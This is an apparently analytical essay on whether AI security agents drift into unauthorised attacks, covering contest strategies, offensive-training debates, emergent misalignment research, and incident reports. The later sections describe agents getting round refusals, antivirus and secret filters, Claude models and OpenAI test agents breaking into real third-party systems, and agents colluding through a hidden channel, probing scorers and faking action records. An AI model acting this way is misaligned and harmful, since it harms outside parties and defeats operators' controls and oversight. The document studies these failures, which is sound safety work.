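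Mayhem patched only ten programs. It also broke down and captured no flags after round 49. It still won, partly because a machine that had stopped competing still earned points for services that nobody attacked. According to fuzyll's data, Mayhem earned 2,700 points per round from round 81 to round 91, exactly what an idle machine would have earned.

Mechanical Phish attacked as soon and as often as it could, a strategy Shellphish called "Total War." It also patched nearly every service once, whether or not anyone had attacked it, because Shellphish expected rivals to exploit about 70 percent of them.

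Under the scoring rule, whether an early patch was worthwhile depended heavily on that estimate. Let p be the chance that rivals will break into an unpatched service, and k the number of later rounds in which they would do so. For a team with no exploit of its own, an early patch loses 200 points and saves 100pk points on average, so it gains points overall only if k is greater than 2/p. At the expected 70 percent, a patch has to prevent three rounds of successful attacks. At the actual rate of 20 in 82, it has to prevent more than eight rounds, and fuzyll's data imply that the average service was in play for only about 17 rounds. Patches could also fail, and Mechanical Phish had to withdraw 17 of the 78 it produced because they broke the program or slowed it too much.

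Shellphish put the cost of patching downtime at about 17,000 points, and they recalculated the final with other strategies:

| Mechanical Phish's strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Patch nearly everything (actual) | 254,452 | Third |
| Never patch, but attack | 267,065 | Second |
| Patch only after attacking | 271,506 | First |
| Do nothing | 255,678 | Third |

For the contest's most successful attacker, attacking without patching was worth 11,387 points more than doing nothing, a gain of about 4 percent. The scoring rule allowed attacks to double a machine's score, but exploits were too rare and worked against too few rivals for the total to come close to doubling.

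### Traps, backdoors and wasted processor time

Because rivals could download every patched program, teams had reason to make their patches hard to study. Shellphish describe several ways Mechanical Phish did this. It added code that checked whether a program was running inside an analysis tool, and code designed to stall or overload such tools. It planted fake weaknesses so that rivals would waste time building exploits that could not work. It also put a real backdoor, a hidden way in, into every patched program, so that it could break into a rival's system if the rival copied the program and ran it as its own.

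Price and colleagues found that several other teams had put backdoors in their patches. The backdoors went unused because no machine redeployed a rival's backdoored program. They also found that one team had added a honeypot, a flaw that looked easy to exploit but could not be reached on the contest's hardware. Several opponents attacked it.

A backdoor in one's own program passes the ownership test. It becomes a means of attack only if someone else runs the copy, much as a tracking file does nothing until a thief opens it. Shellphish's patched programs also contained code to obstruct analysis, and some of them broke the organizers' live display for the audience, which relied on the same kind of tool that the code was meant to stall.

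One team's exploits kept running after they had scored, in an endless loop that used up the victim's processor time and could slow its other services. The organizers had limited the number of attacks per round to prevent machines from overwhelming each other. Price and colleagues suspect the team was responding to the scoring, which counted response time toward availability. They did not measure whether the loops affected anyone's score.

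These features resemble an attacker's habits, but Shellphish's account makes clear that people designed theirs. Mechanical Phish inserted the backdoors automatically, but its builders had written both the backdoor and the instruction to insert it. Price and colleagues likewise attribute the other teams' backdoors to the teams rather than to their machines. Brumley similarly writes of attack in general that a machine looks only for the kinds of flaw "it has been programmed to look for."

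The known cases of unintended behavior by the machines are malfunctions. A timing error made Mechanical Phish submit different patches for the same program in successive rounds, and each submission caused another round of downtime. Another machine replaced working exploits with random guesses at the secret data and stopped scoring, although one of its guesses was correct. Its builders had programmed it to guess when it had no working exploit, which made sense because the rules allowed ten attempts per round against each rival service and did not penalize failure.

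The contest is better evidence about incentives than about drift. The rules let rivals inspect patches, rewarded attacks and did not penalize failed ones, and several teams of people independently responded with backdoors and decoys. A learning agent with the same options and scoring would face the same incentives, but the 2016 machines did not learn their strategies as such an agent would, so their behavior is not evidence of whether it would respond as the people did.

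### When to attack, patch or keep quiet

A machine that finds a flaw in software its rivals also run can attack them, patch its own copy, or do nothing. Attacking earns points, but the victim may record the exploit and send it back. Patching protects the machine, but rivals can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Doing nothing avoids both risks but leaves the machine exposed if a rival finds the same flaw.

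*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models this problem mathematically as a game between two players who run the same software. Each may discover a flaw at some point without knowing whether the other has. In each round, a player who knows of the flaw can attack, patch or wait. The victim of an attack may recover the exploit and reuse it, which the paper calls a ricochet, and a patch may reveal the flaw to the opponent. Each player has to estimate the probability that its opponent also knows of the flaw. The best move depends on that estimate and on how quickly the opponent can copy an exploit or learn from a patch.

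The Cyber Grand Challenge's scoring gives a simple example of the trade-off. Suppose a team has an exploit that beats three of six rivals, no rival has found the flaw yet, and T rounds remain. If the team keeps quiet, it scores 200 points per round. If it attacks, it scores 300 per round until a rival copies the exploit and turns it on the team's own unpatched service, after which it scores 150. When the copying takes c rounds, attacking is better than keeping quiet only if:

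300c + 150(T − c) > 200T

This simplifies to c > T/3, so with twelve rounds left, a team that never patches gains by attacking only if its rivals need more than four rounds to copy the exploit.

Patching soon after the first attack changes the result. The team loses one round of points, but if the patch is in place before anyone copies the exploit, it can keep scoring 300 points a round. Its total is 300(T − 1), which exceeds 200T when more than three rounds remain. With twelve rounds left, the team scores 3,300 points, compared with 2,400 for not attacking. This fits Shellphish's recalculation, in which patching after attacking would have won the contest.

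When Mechanical Phish had an exploit ready for a service it was due to patch, its builders had it wait one more round so that the exploit could run first. This left a known flaw open in its own software for that round. The delay is harmless in a contest, but an agent on a real network that earned credit for successful attacks as well as for protection would have the same reason to postpone a repair, or to avoid telling other users of the software about the flaw. Rewarding offense can therefore make an agent worse at defense even if it never attacks anyone outside its authorized scope.

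### The AI Cyber Challenge drops the rivals

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and had no attacks between teams. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call it the largest competition so far for building fully autonomous systems of this type. The systems combined language models with older program-analysis methods and worked on real open-source software. Dotterrer and colleagues note that the 2016 machines' methods were closely tied to that contest's own program format and did not carry over to ordinary software.

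Seven teams reached the final, which DARPA held in four rounds during 2025, with only the last round counting. According to AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organizers' software sent each system a series of tasks and evaluated its answers. The systems earned points by finding flaws and repairing them. They had no rival service to break into, so they had no reason to hide a flaw from an opponent, booby-trap a patch or delay a repair until an exploit had run.

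Team Atlanta won the final, ahead of Trail of Bits and Theori. Together, the seven systems found 54 of the flaws the organizers planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody planted.

The two contests used different software and methods and were separated by nine years of progress, so these results cannot be credited to the new rules. The comparison does show that a contest can develop automated defense without rewarding machines for attacking each other, but not that the resulting systems lack offensive capability. A system that can find an unknown flaw in widely used software can do much of an attacker's work. The new rules removed the reward for using that ability against others, along with any opportunity to do so during the contest.

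### Language-model agents in attack/defense matches

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) returned to the older format with language-model agents, running 23 matches on Hack The Box, a commercial platform for hacking practice. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested.

Each match had two teams and lasted 15 minutes. The teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each ran a blue agent and a red agent at the same time, both using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The blue agent had full administrator access to its own team's machine, while the red agent had only the address of the opponent's machine. The agents had instructions not to flood or destroy systems. Teams could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping their services running.

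The two teams in each match gave the study 46 results for attack and 46 for defense:

| Outcome | Teams that achieved it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red agent gained initial access | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
| Blue agent patched at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| Patched, and services stayed fully available | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
| Patched, fully available, and no intrusion | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |

Judged by patching alone, the defenders did almost twice as well as the attackers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). When they also had to keep every service running, their success rate fell by more than half and they no longer had a significant advantage. Under the strictest measure, the defenders did worse than the attackers, but not significantly.

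The sample is too small to establish Balassone and colleagues' conclusion that attack and defense were about equally difficult under realistic conditions. For patching with full availability, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 14-point advantage for defenders to a 22-point advantage for attackers. The results were also less independent than the statistical test assumes, because both teams in a match faced the same machine. In 16 of the 23 matches, either both teams patched a flaw or neither did. The measure of complete defense also depends on the opponent, because a blue agent could get credit for preventing an intrusion when the red agent had failed to find a way in. Newer models might change both sides' results considerably.

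The defenders had poor availability because blue agents often disrupted services by changing parts of the machine that had nothing wrong with them, such as the remote login settings. People had to step in to redirect the agents. Captured flags decided only three of the 11 matches that had a winner. Most of the others went to the team that kept its own services running better, as in much of the Cyber Grand Challenge.

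This platform adds attack points to availability points, so damage to a team's own services lowers its total score less. In one match, a team captured both of its opponent's flags for 300 points while its own availability score fell to 50 out of 200, and it won by 350 to 100. The Cyber Grand Challenge's formula multiplied the scores, so a service that was down would have earned nothing, however successful the team's attack on the same service at a rival.

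The blue agents made their mistakes on their own team's machine, so these were not offensive behavior. But unlike the defenders in CAGE, these agents had a command line, so they were not restricted to a fixed list of actions that ruled out attacks. The study recorded whether they found and patched flaws, but not whether they tried to reach the opponent's machine. Each blue agent also worked beside a red agent whose job was to attack, so it had little reason to attack.

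## Teaching defenders to attack, and whether the lesson spreads

Some researchers think that defenders need offensive skills outside contests too. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that criminals will soon attack with AI agents whatever developers do, and that defenders have to build such agents first. If developers follow this advice, it will matter whether training a model to attack on request also makes it more likely to attack unasked.

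### The case for offensive training

The argument starts from cost. Building a working exploit takes expert labor, and the labor costs the same however many people use the target program. Criminals therefore concentrate on widely used software or send everyone the same generic attack. A simple formula captures the reasoning. If a program has N users, an attacker's expected profit from it is:

profit = N(pv − c) − F

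F is the cost of developing the exploit, c is the cost of each attempt, p is the chance that an attempt works, and v is what a successful intrusion earns. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and works one time in twenty, and a success earns $2,000. The attacker then makes an average of $90 per user attacked, before the cost of developing the exploit. An exploit that takes $40,000 of expert labor is profitable only against programs with at least 445 users. If an AI agent can build it for $1,000, twelve users are enough, so systems that were too small or obscure to be worth attacking become profitable targets.

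Zhuo and colleagues also argue that developers' existing safeguards won't stop these attackers. Removing hacking material from training data leaves intact the general reasoning and coding ability that attacks depend on. Anyone can download an open-weight model and cheaply retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Filters that check answers one at a time miss attacks whose individual steps look harmless. The researchers also think tools that only detect flaws don't help enough, because such tools are poor at predicting how an attack will unfold.

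Zhuo and colleagues want agents that can find unknown flaws in large programs, write exploits for them, and carry out every stage of an intrusion. Existing tests omit some of these stages, such as combining several exploits or controlling hijacked machines remotely. Most offensive agents in early 2026 followed workflows designed by human experts. Zhuo and colleagues propose instead to train models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, in closed practice networks called cyber ranges. The method suits this setting because an exploit either works or fails, which makes the reward easy to compute, and because an agent may find methods that no person has written down.

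The paper pairs this with three safeguards. Developers would test each version of an offensive model and assign it to a tier that limits where and how it may operate. Offensive agents would run only in audited ranges cut off from the public internet, with tamper-evident logs of their actions. Companies would deploy separate, defensive-only agents, which would receive the offensive agents' findings as suggested patches and regression tests.

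### Objections and replies

Zhuo and colleagues answer several objections, including that expert hacking is hard to teach because records of complex real attacks are scarce, labeling them takes expertise, and current agents handle specialist security tools badly. Even if the training succeeded, keeping the skill away from criminals would be harder still. They mostly concede this and suggest strict access control, since training a model to refuse the wrong users may not be enough. But they also criticize existing safeguards partly because restricted models leak or get copied. I think this is the weakest point in their argument, because the offensive models they recommend would run the same risk, and a leaked one might be better than anything the thieves could have built.

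A second objection is that criminals may not adopt AI agents widely, because attacks need stealth and reliability that agents lack. Zhuo and colleagues reply that phishing kits and early exploit tools were also unreliable but spread because they were cheap. Later events support their reply. According to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), Italian and Swiss agencies warned in November 2026 of automated attacks using several agent-based tools. The Italian agency added that the tools give even loosely organized attackers a reach that once required skilled operators.

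AI progress might also stall, making the effort unnecessary. The reply is that current systems already strain defenses and that counting on a stall is a gamble. The hacking scores of 2026 models, discussed below, show no sign of a stall.

None of these objections concerns the model's own behavior. A closed range would contain an agent that had become too ready to attack, but only while the agent stayed there. Separating offensive and defensive agents protects against this problem only if the deployed agent is a different model or has a much narrower action set. An offensive model reassigned to defense would keep whatever habits it had learned.

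### Attacking a copy of one's own network

Companies already pay penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do. Agents could do this more often, and on software that nobody would pay a person to examine. Repeating an attack is also the most direct way to test a repair, since a firewall rule can look correct and still miss the route an intruder takes.

*COHORT* describes a system that does this on an emulated company network running real firewall, router and switch software. A program called Caldera carries out a scripted attack from a machine it already controls. One language-model agent reads the record of the attack and suggests a defense, another turns the suggestion into device commands, and a third criticizes the commands so that the second can revise them. Caldera then repeats the same attack, and a judging agent compares the two runs:

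effectiveness = share of attack steps that succeeded before − share that succeeded after

If an eight-step attack completes all eight steps before the repair and six after it, the repair scores 1 − 6/8 = 0.25. A repair counts as a success if its score is above zero and the compromised machine can still reach both an internal machine and the internet. The second condition stops the agents from succeeding by disconnecting everything.

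The researchers ran four attacks, including ransomware and data theft, on networks of three sizes. The full team of agents, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, succeeded with 46.7 percent of its repairs, while a single agent doing all three design jobs succeeded with 10.7 percent. Most of the gain came from dividing the work, since a team that didn't revise after criticism still reached 38.6 percent.

Repeating the attack exposed errors that weren't visible in the commands. Restrictions on individual machines, such as tighter permissions, succeeded 63.3 percent of the time, but filtering by network devices succeeded only 5.8 percent. The filtering rules were often well formed but in the wrong place, or came after another rule that had already let the traffic through. Other repairs disabled one of the attacker's tools but left an equivalent one working.

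The success rate can make the defense look more effective than it is, because blocking a single step counts as a success even if the intruder still reaches the goal. Combining the approved repairs lowered the share of successful attack steps by about 52 percentage points, and further repairs then added little. Caldera also never changed its plan in response to a defense, whereas a human intruder would.

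*COHORT* uses attacks to test defenses without teaching a model to attack. People wrote the attack scripts, Caldera runs them, and the language-model agents produce only configuration changes, which engineers review before anyone applies them to a real network. The system can therefore test defenses only against attacks that someone has already recorded, whereas Zhuo and colleagues want agents that find new ones. Even COHORT needs containment. The paper reports that a routine run revealed a known container-escape weakness, which lets software get out of the compartment meant to isolate it, but gives too little detail to show whether an agent used the weakness or only revealed it.

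### Emergent misalignment

Offensive training clearly makes models more capable. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports that models trained on hacking-contest exercises performed comparably to leading proprietary systems. Whether such training also makes models more inclined to attack is a separate question, and the best-known reason to worry that it does comes from experiments on insecure code.

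In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a narrow set of examples. In each example, the assistant answered a programming request with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked questions unrelated to code. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

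The original experiment had two controls. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues suggested that unrequested sabotage implies a malicious assistant. An agent that attacks a practice network at its owner's request is closer to the teaching case, so the original result suggests that well-labeled offensive training would have little effect on other behavior.

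The 2026 experiments weaken that prediction. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, or trained on the conversations afterwards, and then asked the models eight open-ended questions. They asked them once plainly and once with a framing that resembled the training data, such as an instruction to give the answer as a string of Python code. The table shows the share of answers that judges rated misaligned:

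| Model and training | Plain questions | Questions framed like the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | Near zero | 7.1% |

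The last row is the most relevant to security training. GPT-4.1 still gave some misaligned answers after training on data that explained the flawed code was wanted for a class. GPT-4o, trained on the same data, gave them only 0.3 percent of the time.

A defense agent works almost entirely with alerts, logs and command lines, which look much like the contents of a cyber range. If offensive training left a conditional habit of this kind, general safety questions might not reveal it, but the agent's daily work might trigger it. This is an inference from small experiments on old models, in which judges graded written answers and no model had a network to attack.

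A model trained in a range would also learn from its own attempts instead of examples written elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues tested a similar difference by training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, under a standing instruction that made the wrong answers part of the task. When they repeated that instruction after training, the model still gave misaligned answers 11.6 percent of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6 percent if it had trained on another model's.

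Researchers have since reproduced emergent misalignment well outside programming. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) list further cases across several model families, including models trained on bad advice and models that learned to cheat on how their work was scored. They also warn that reported rates depend heavily on the questions, the judging model and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned, so figures such as 40.7 percent and 7.1 percent are not comparable. The kind of misbehavior varies too. In earlier work they cite, models trained on insecure code leaned toward seeking control and violating privacy, while those trained on incorrect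 advice gave directly harmful recommendations. The first pattern is closer to what people fear from a defense agent.

The benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built would not settle the question for such an agent. It is meant to measure how far misalignment spreads, so it discards test questions from the subject on which a model was trained. Requests for malware, for example, do not count for a model trained on insecure code. That makes sense for their purpose, but for a model trained on hacking, the discarded questions would be among the most important.

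### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a model on offensive security tasks and then measured how often it attacked unasked. The closest is *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025), which fine-tuned models on security data and found that they became more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which planted text overrides a model's instructions, and more likely to disclose sensitive information. Both are failures to resist someone else's manipulation, and a model could get worse at resisting it without becoming more likely to attack on its own.

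The security content may not have caused the decline. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which training on grade-school mathematics weakened the safeguards of a Llama 2 model. An experiment on propensity to attack would therefore need a comparison model with the same amount of training on harmless tasks. It would also have to give both models opportunities to attack without asking them to.

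Offensive training could plausibly raise an agent's propensity to attack without giving it a malicious persona. In a cyber range, the owner has authorized attacks on every machine. If the reward counts only working exploits, the agent never practices leaving a reachable machine alone, so it doesn't learn to distinguish machines it can break into from those it is allowed to break into. The CAGE reward has the same gap, though the agents there had no outside targets. Range designers could add off-limits machines and penalize the agent for touching them. However, it is untested whether offensive training raises propensity in this way, or whether restraint learned in a range would carry over to a real network.

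In the meantime, many developers will have only capability results to rely on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the less a company knows about the conditions its agent will face, the more its testing has to focus on what the agent can do. This clearly applies to defense agents, because their opponents choose those conditions.

### Trying to leave the skill out

If offensive skill is risky, a developer might try not to teach it, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's earlier K3 with much more training after the initial stage, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas. According to Maier's (2026) summary of the company's account in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model's hacking ability rose steadily as this later training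 increased. Moonshot attributed the rise to security content in the training text and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, which is hard to reconcile with the security tasks.

Moonshot removed the security material at both stages but, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports, kept general coding. It then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

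| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 percent for the unfiltered version to 19 percent for the released one. The released model still improved on K3 by 47.7 points, compared with 57.2 for the unfiltered version, so it kept about five-sixths of the gain.

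Unless the filter missed a great deal, most of the improvement came from training that was not about security. This is plausible because writing an exploit takes much the same skills as difficult programming. Both involve reading unfamiliar code, working out what a program will do with an odd input, and correcting failed attempts. The result also fits Zhuo and colleagues' claim that filtering data leaves the main source of offensive ability in place.

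The comparison can't show what a model trained without any material on attacks could do. K3.1 Pro began as K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, and filtering the later training data did not erase what K3 had learned. General coding practice may have made that earlier training more useful. An experiment that filtered the data from the start of training might find a larger drop.

Keeping offensive material out of a defense agent's training may avoid raising its propensity to attack, but is likely to reduce its capability only modestly. A lower capability score also doesn't guarantee restraint. Constantin notes that K3, which has by far the lowest hacking score in the table, escaped a test sandbox in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers.

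### A misused tool is not a drifting agent

Some of the harm attributed to offensive AI occurs without any change in an agent's behavior. CyberStrikeAI was an open-source platform that used AI to carry out penetration tests. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, acquired it in late September 2026 and withdrew it about two months later because attackers were using it. Its documentation restricted testing to systems that users owned or had explicit permission to test, according to The Hacker News. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky nevertheless found it in a campaign against educational organizations in Africa and Latin America, where it helped intruders go from exploring a network to controlling all of it.

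These intrusions were offensive behavior, because the systems' owners had not authorized them, but they were not drift. ThreatBook's product was supposed to break into the systems its users pointed it at, and the users pointed it at unlawful targets. The cases are easy to mistake for drift because the tool chose many of the steps for entering those targets itself.

The agent would have drifted if a tester had aimed the platform at one company's network, with that company's permission, and the agent had then broken into a supplier nobody had mentioned. Vetting customers would not prevent that, because the customer would have done nothing wrong. Vetting and withdrawal are remedies for misuse, and even against misuse they came late for CyberStrikeAI. Users had made more than 1,300 copies of the project before ThreatBook removed it, and independent versions remained available afterwards.

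## Crossing boundaries when a task is blocked

A language-model agent could also turn to offensive behavior mid-task, with no further training. This can happen when something blocks the agent's goal and its tools are broad enough to get past the block. Suppose an agent is told to repair a file server and its first command returns "access denied." It could report this and stop, or it could treat the security control as another technical problem to solve, searching nearby files for an administrator's password and using it.

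In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) examined three programs that run these agents and found that all three returned a refusal to the model in the same form as a tool failure, so only the wording distinguished them. Users usually want an agent to try another route after a tool fails, but doing so after a refusal is offensive behavior because it defeats a control that the operator set.

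### Irregular's simulated company

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, looked for this behavior in ordinary office work. Its *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, describes how agents running on publicly available models carried out three routine tasks on a working network built for a fictional company, MegaCorp.

One task was research in the company's wiki. A lead agent passed requests to an analyst agent, which could run any code and had an ordinary employee's login. When a user asked for details from a document open only to administrators, the analyst reported that it had no access. The lead agent refused to accept this and, in some runs, ordered the analyst to exploit the wiki. The analyst then studied the wiki's source code, found a flaw, gave itself administrator access and delivered the information.

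Another agent saved files to a backup server. Antivirus software blocked one download because the file was malware. The agent tried to turn the antivirus software off but lacked the rights. It then came across an administrator's password in an unrelated script, used it to turn off the protection, and completed the download.

In the remaining task, two agents drafted social media posts. A user demanded a post containing the login details of a company system, but a filter that checks outgoing text for secrets blocked it. In some runs, the agents reworded or disguised the password until the filter missed it. Sometimes one agent had first talked the other out of its objection that publishing a password was unsafe.

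According to Irregular's online summary, the offensive behavior occurred in "a meaningful fraction of runs," but neither the summary nor the full report gives a figure. The full report suggests that refusal was common. The backup agent was likely to give up once the antivirus software intervened, and the sequence above comes from a single run. The posting agents refused in most runs, and the most elaborate disguise for the password was rare. The experiments therefore show that commercial models can behave this way, but not how readily they do.

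Irregular identifies four contributing factors. The agents could run any command. Their instructions urged them to show initiative and finish the job. Error messages and security notices prompted them to look for flaws, as they might prompt a human hacker. Agents working together could also get stuck in a loop, each pushing the other toward more extreme measures because neither could finish or stop.

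### How much the prompts contributed

The lead agent's instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!" and told it to have analysts "creatively work around any obstacles." The backup agent's instructions included "Don't accept errors for any reason." None of the prompts mentioned security, and Irregular considers such forceful language normal among people who build agents. But an agent can easily interpret an instruction to accept no errors as an instruction to get past refusals. The lead agent had also ordered the analyst to attack the wiki before the analyst did so.

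The summary's claim that "No adversarial prompting was involved" is true only of the wiki task. In the other two, a malicious user asked the backup agent for malware and falsely told the posting agents that management had approved the post. Although the user supplied the harmful goal, the agents chose to defeat the controls that blocked it.

Irregular had also supplied the means to cross boundaries, including the flaw, the stray password and a wiki error page that pointed to a list of past security problems. It reports no runs with calmer prompts or narrower tools, so its experiments cannot show how much each factor contributed.

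Lian and colleagues made a controlled comparison in a study with no attacker. In each of 43 scenarios, one tool call failed and a different tool could produce the same effect. The researchers varied the reason given for the failure and whether the agent saw a suggestion to try something else. Without a suggestion, seven of the nine models bypassed a policy refusal in 3 to 30 percent of runs. Adding a one-sentence suggestion, of the kind developers write to help with broken tools, raised this to between 46 and 100 percent. The seriousness of the action did little to prevent this. When refusals came with a suggestion, agents bypassed 62 percent of those covering high-risk actions, such as disabling multifactor authentication.

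In another test, on a working agent system, an older model, GPT-4o mini, put a customer list into a folder shared with an outside vendor. It did so in nine of ten runs when the refusal came with a hint, and in no runs without the hint. It used a tool that the rules did not cover, rather than the forbidden tool or the one named in the hint. The hint seems to have mainly encouraged the model to continue.

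These rates do not carry over directly to hacking, because the agent was always allowed to use the alternative tool. But they show that an obstacle alone produces some of this behavior and that mild encouragement produces much more. Irregular's prompts were much stronger, so they probably had a large effect.

The behavior also occurs outside experiments. Irregular cites a coding agent that, in February 2026, ran into an authentication barrier while trying to stop a web server. The agent found another way to get full administrative control instead of reporting the problem.

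### Claude models that left their test environment

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations during security tests. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident, from January. All four incidents occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. Irregular had built the test environment.

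Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error left the internet reachable. The prompts set no limits on where the models could look.

Three of the incidents began when the assigned target was unreachable or too hard to break into:

- Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its fictional target without success. It then found a real company with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' records and deleted an account.
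- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It went looking for the target and broke into a neighboring system that belonged to someone else.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command for quitting did not work, and it eventually entered a third party's machine.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository of Python software. The model had difficulty registering an account and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

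Early in the run, the model had reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet it could see was simulated and explained away later evidence against this. Anthropic showed the run's outputs, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

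Anthropic's July account described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." The September assessment revised this, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

An experiment with Mythos 5 supports the revision. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model went ahead with the attack about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package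 by its original route.

Clear statements about permission had more effect. The table shows how often two of the models held back when Anthropic replayed their runs with different text added. The two models were measured differently, so the figures can be compared only within each model.

| Model | Text added before the harmful step | Replays in which the model held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | 0% |
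| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the task's scope, three turns earlier | 40% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, immediately before | 90% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 31% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company was real | 33% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the target that access was not permitted | 77% |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note prohibiting access | 100% |

The reminder to Mythos 5 lost more than half its effect after three turns of the model's own activity. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues what it is doing largely because it has already started.

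Permission to quit also affected behavior. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, the model quit in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit without being told it could. At least part of the pressure on these models came from having a task they could not finish or quit.

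Anthropic was assessing its own models, and its replays began partway through runs that were already going wrong. It has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, for a separate investigation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR had already investigated a larger incident at OpenAI, in which agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw. Their instructions made clear that they should use only that flaw and that other methods would fail.

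The specified flaw could not be exploited in an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software store, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents used this message board in July 2026, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

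METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI's scoring software worked. They had already found a way to calculate the correct answers without using the specified flaw, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained improperly. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer. That interest was the main motive for about 60 percent, while about 30 percent mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

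OpenAI ran no such check, so the answers the agents already had would have passed. Their mistaken belief that it did also led some of them to work on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of such falsification.

Unlike Mythos 5, these agents did not usually convince themselves that the outside systems were part of the exercise. One noted that the user had authorized only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it." A few showed restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Across about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it did.

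The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and far more text than they could read, so AI agents did much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 percent of the attackers. METR caught some of the agents' errors and expects that others remain. It checked the classification of motives only lightly, so the percentages for motives are less certain than the basic account of what happened.

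### What the incidents show about defenders

These incidents show how models chose new targets and methods when the assigned ones failed. Because all the agents had orders to attack something and the developers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, the incidents cannot show how often a defense agent would start an attack.

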